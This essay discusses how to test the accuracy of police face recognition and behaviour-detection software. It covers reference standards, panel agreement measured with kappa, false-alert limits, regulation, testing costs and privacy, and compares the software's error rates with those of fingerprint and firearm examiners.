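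Face recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York's police in the first five years they used it, but that number alone is not enough to estimate an error rate. If somebody had checked every arrest and found that none were of innocent people, the rule of three would put the rate of wrongful arrests below about 0.1%, which would be strong evidence for the technology.

An audit cannot show what would have happened without the software. Yeung and Li write that whether live face recognition makes police better at finding wanted people "remains unknown". For less serious crimes, a force could randomly choose half the cases to search immediately and search the rest a month later. It could then compare how many cases it had solved in each half by the end of the month, and later how many wrongful arrests had come from each. If the searches did not help solve additional cases, even a small number of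 wrongful arrests would count against them.

### When there is no right answer to test against

All these tests need a reference standard, an independent way to find out the right answer. For identity, the testers know who the volunteers are. The second phase of the Berlin trial tested whether software could detect suspicious behaviour, stray objects and dangerous situations, such as a person in distress. Some of these have a reference standard, because actors can stage a fight or collapse on a platform and testers can count how often the software detects it. But actors cannot stage "suspicious" behaviour until someone decides what counts as suspicious.

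One possible reference standard is a panel of independent people who watch the same recordings without seeing the software's answer. The testers should then report how far the panel agreed, because a high percentage can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose two officers watch 100 clips and each calls ten of them suspicious. They agree that four clips are suspicious and that 84 are not, so they agree on 88%. But two people who each picked ten clips at random would agree on 82% on average. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

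$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.33$$

The officers' agreement beyond chance is only a third of the maximum possible. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, and software trained to predict the vote could look very accurate. Testers should therefore publish every panel member's answers and report results separately for clips on which the panel was unanimous and clips on which it was split. On the split clips, "accuracy" only means matching the majority. Even when the panel is unanimous, its members may share a prejudice.

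Later events are a better standard for checking factual claims. If software labels a man a thief, a court may eventually decide whether he stole anything. But courts try only the people police charge, and if the prosecution relied on the software's output, a conviction is not an independent check of that output.

It is also hard to test how many people the software misses. Suppose a program flags 100 of 10,000 passers-by as likely to carry a knife, and the police search them and find knives on 20 of them. The police now know that 80 of the alerts were wrong, but to learn how many knives the program missed, they would have to search a random sample of the other 9,900 people. The law will often forbid this because there are no grounds for suspecting them.

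No test can justify leaving a decision to software if the people affected dispute what a right answer would be, or if acting on the software's answer destroys the evidence that it was wrong. Detaining everyone whom a program classifies as dangerous has both problems, because people disagree about what counts as dangerous and no one can find out what a detained person would have done if left free. A test also can't replace a hearing where someone is entitled to explain himself, because his explanation was not in the images the software analyzed. Some narrower uses can be tested quite well, such as a program that detects a person lying on a railway platform and alerts a member of staff, who goes to look and decides what to do.

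### What existing rules require

Few official rules set a numerical limit. The College of Policing sets one for live cameras, one false alert per 1,000 people, which the National Physical Laboratory used in its Corsight test. This limit is easy to understand and check, but it is very lenient. An estimated 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street during an eight-hour deployment in July 2022, so the limit would have allowed 38 false alerts that day, or about one every 13 minutes. At the rate the Metropolitan Police reported for 2024–25, a crowd of that size every day would produce one false alert about every nine days.

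The limit also does not ensure that most alerts are right. If 20 of every 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, a system that finds 89% of them and is just within the limit would produce about 18 correct alerts and 100 false ones. The guidance would be stronger if it also set a minimum share of correct alerts and applied the limit to each demographic group.

In 2016, the US president's scientific advisers published a report on forensic methods that compare features, such as those of fingerprints or bullets. Cuellar and colleagues draw on it when they criticise traditional forensic methods for a lack of demonstrated accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same result twice, and reproducible if different examiners agree. The same version of face recognition software normally gives the same two pictures the same score. But two detectives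 may choose different stills from a video, and two reviewers may choose different faces from a list, so a test of forensic quality would have to include the people who use the software.

Yeung and Li explain that under the EU's AI Act, anyone who wants to test certain high-risk systems in the real world needs a market surveillance authority to approve both the test and a plan for it. The act leaves the details of these plans to the European Commission. Yeung and Li want the plans to ensure that tests produce reliable knowledge, protect the people they affect and obey the law. Approval to run a test doesn't establish that the software is good enough. Canmetin and colleagues go further and propose accuracy thresholds for high-stakes uses, which could be legally binding, and secure access to deployment data for independent researchers.

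The ISO/IEC standard explains how to measure error rates but leaves others to decide which rates are acceptable. It requires a test report to include the number of people in the test, but reporting the uncertainty of the results is optional. A police force that commissions a test should insist that the report include both.

### Cost and privacy

A small police force cannot recruit thousands of volunteers and shouldn't have to. One national test could establish the error rates for each group and threshold, while each force tested only its own cameras and reviewers. The Berlin organisers gave each volunteer a 25-euro voucher. At that rate, 3,000 volunteers would cost €75,000 and six groups of 3,000 would cost €450,000, not counting staff. A country could easily pay this, though it would be a lot for one force. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle the Robert Williams case alone. Planted cases and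 audits mainly take up staff time. If a force lacks the staff even for these, it could limit its searches to serious crimes and check every search.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because testing a surveillance system can mean surveilling people. During the first London trials, passers-by had no way to avoid the cameras until the Information Commissioner and campaign groups insisted on one. Some officers treated people who avoided the cameras as suspicious. In Berlin, volunteers had agreed to take part but learned only later that the transmitters also recorded their speed and the temperature. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the South Wales trials unlawful because of failings under data protection, equality and human rights law.

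Good test design reduces the conflict. Volunteers can give informed consent and state their own ethnicity, so nobody has to guess it. Testers can measure most error rates in a street or station closed to the public. When the National Physical Laboratory used recordings of real crowds, it discarded the crowd's alerts and removed the face images before the analysis. Auditors can work with case numbers and publish only totals. A live operational test will still scan people who have not consented, so the police should run one only after the software has passed the tests with volunteers.

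### Is software held to a higher standard?

Defenders of the technology complain that critics demand more of it than of fingerprints or eyewitnesses. Cuellar and colleagues compare the error rates of three methods:

| Method | Misses per million matching pairs | Wrong matches per million non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition software | 600 | 1 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 75,000 | 1,000 |
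| Firearm examiners | 3,700 | 10,100 |

On these figures, a fingerprint examiner is a thousand times as likely as face recognition software to match the wrong person. Cuellar and colleagues warn that the studies behind the table have faced methodological criticism. The figures also describe different tasks. The fingerprint study tested examiners' decisions about the kind of marks found at crime scenes, while the face recognition figures come from NIST's one-to-one test. NIST commonly sets the threshold to give a false match rate of one in a million, so that figure is partly the tester's choice. At that rate, a search of 12 million faces would produce about 12 false matches.

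Fingerprint searches of large databases have the same problem of scale. A fair test would compare a fingerprint search and its examiner with a face search and its reviewer, using real crime scene material for both. The face search might well be more accurate. Face recognition software would almost certainly do better than many eyewitnesses at matching clear pictures of strangers, and rejecting it in favour of untested witnesses would be a mistake.

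The complaint is therefore a good argument for testing the older methods too. Police could plant cases with known answers in fingerprint laboratories, and the 2016 report shows that scientists demanded evidence for these methods as well. But one reason to be stricter with software is that a badly chosen threshold affects every search until somebody changes it, whereas an unreliable witness usually affects one case. Software is also much easier to test than a witness, because testers can run it on 3,000 strangers' faces and repeat the test after an update.
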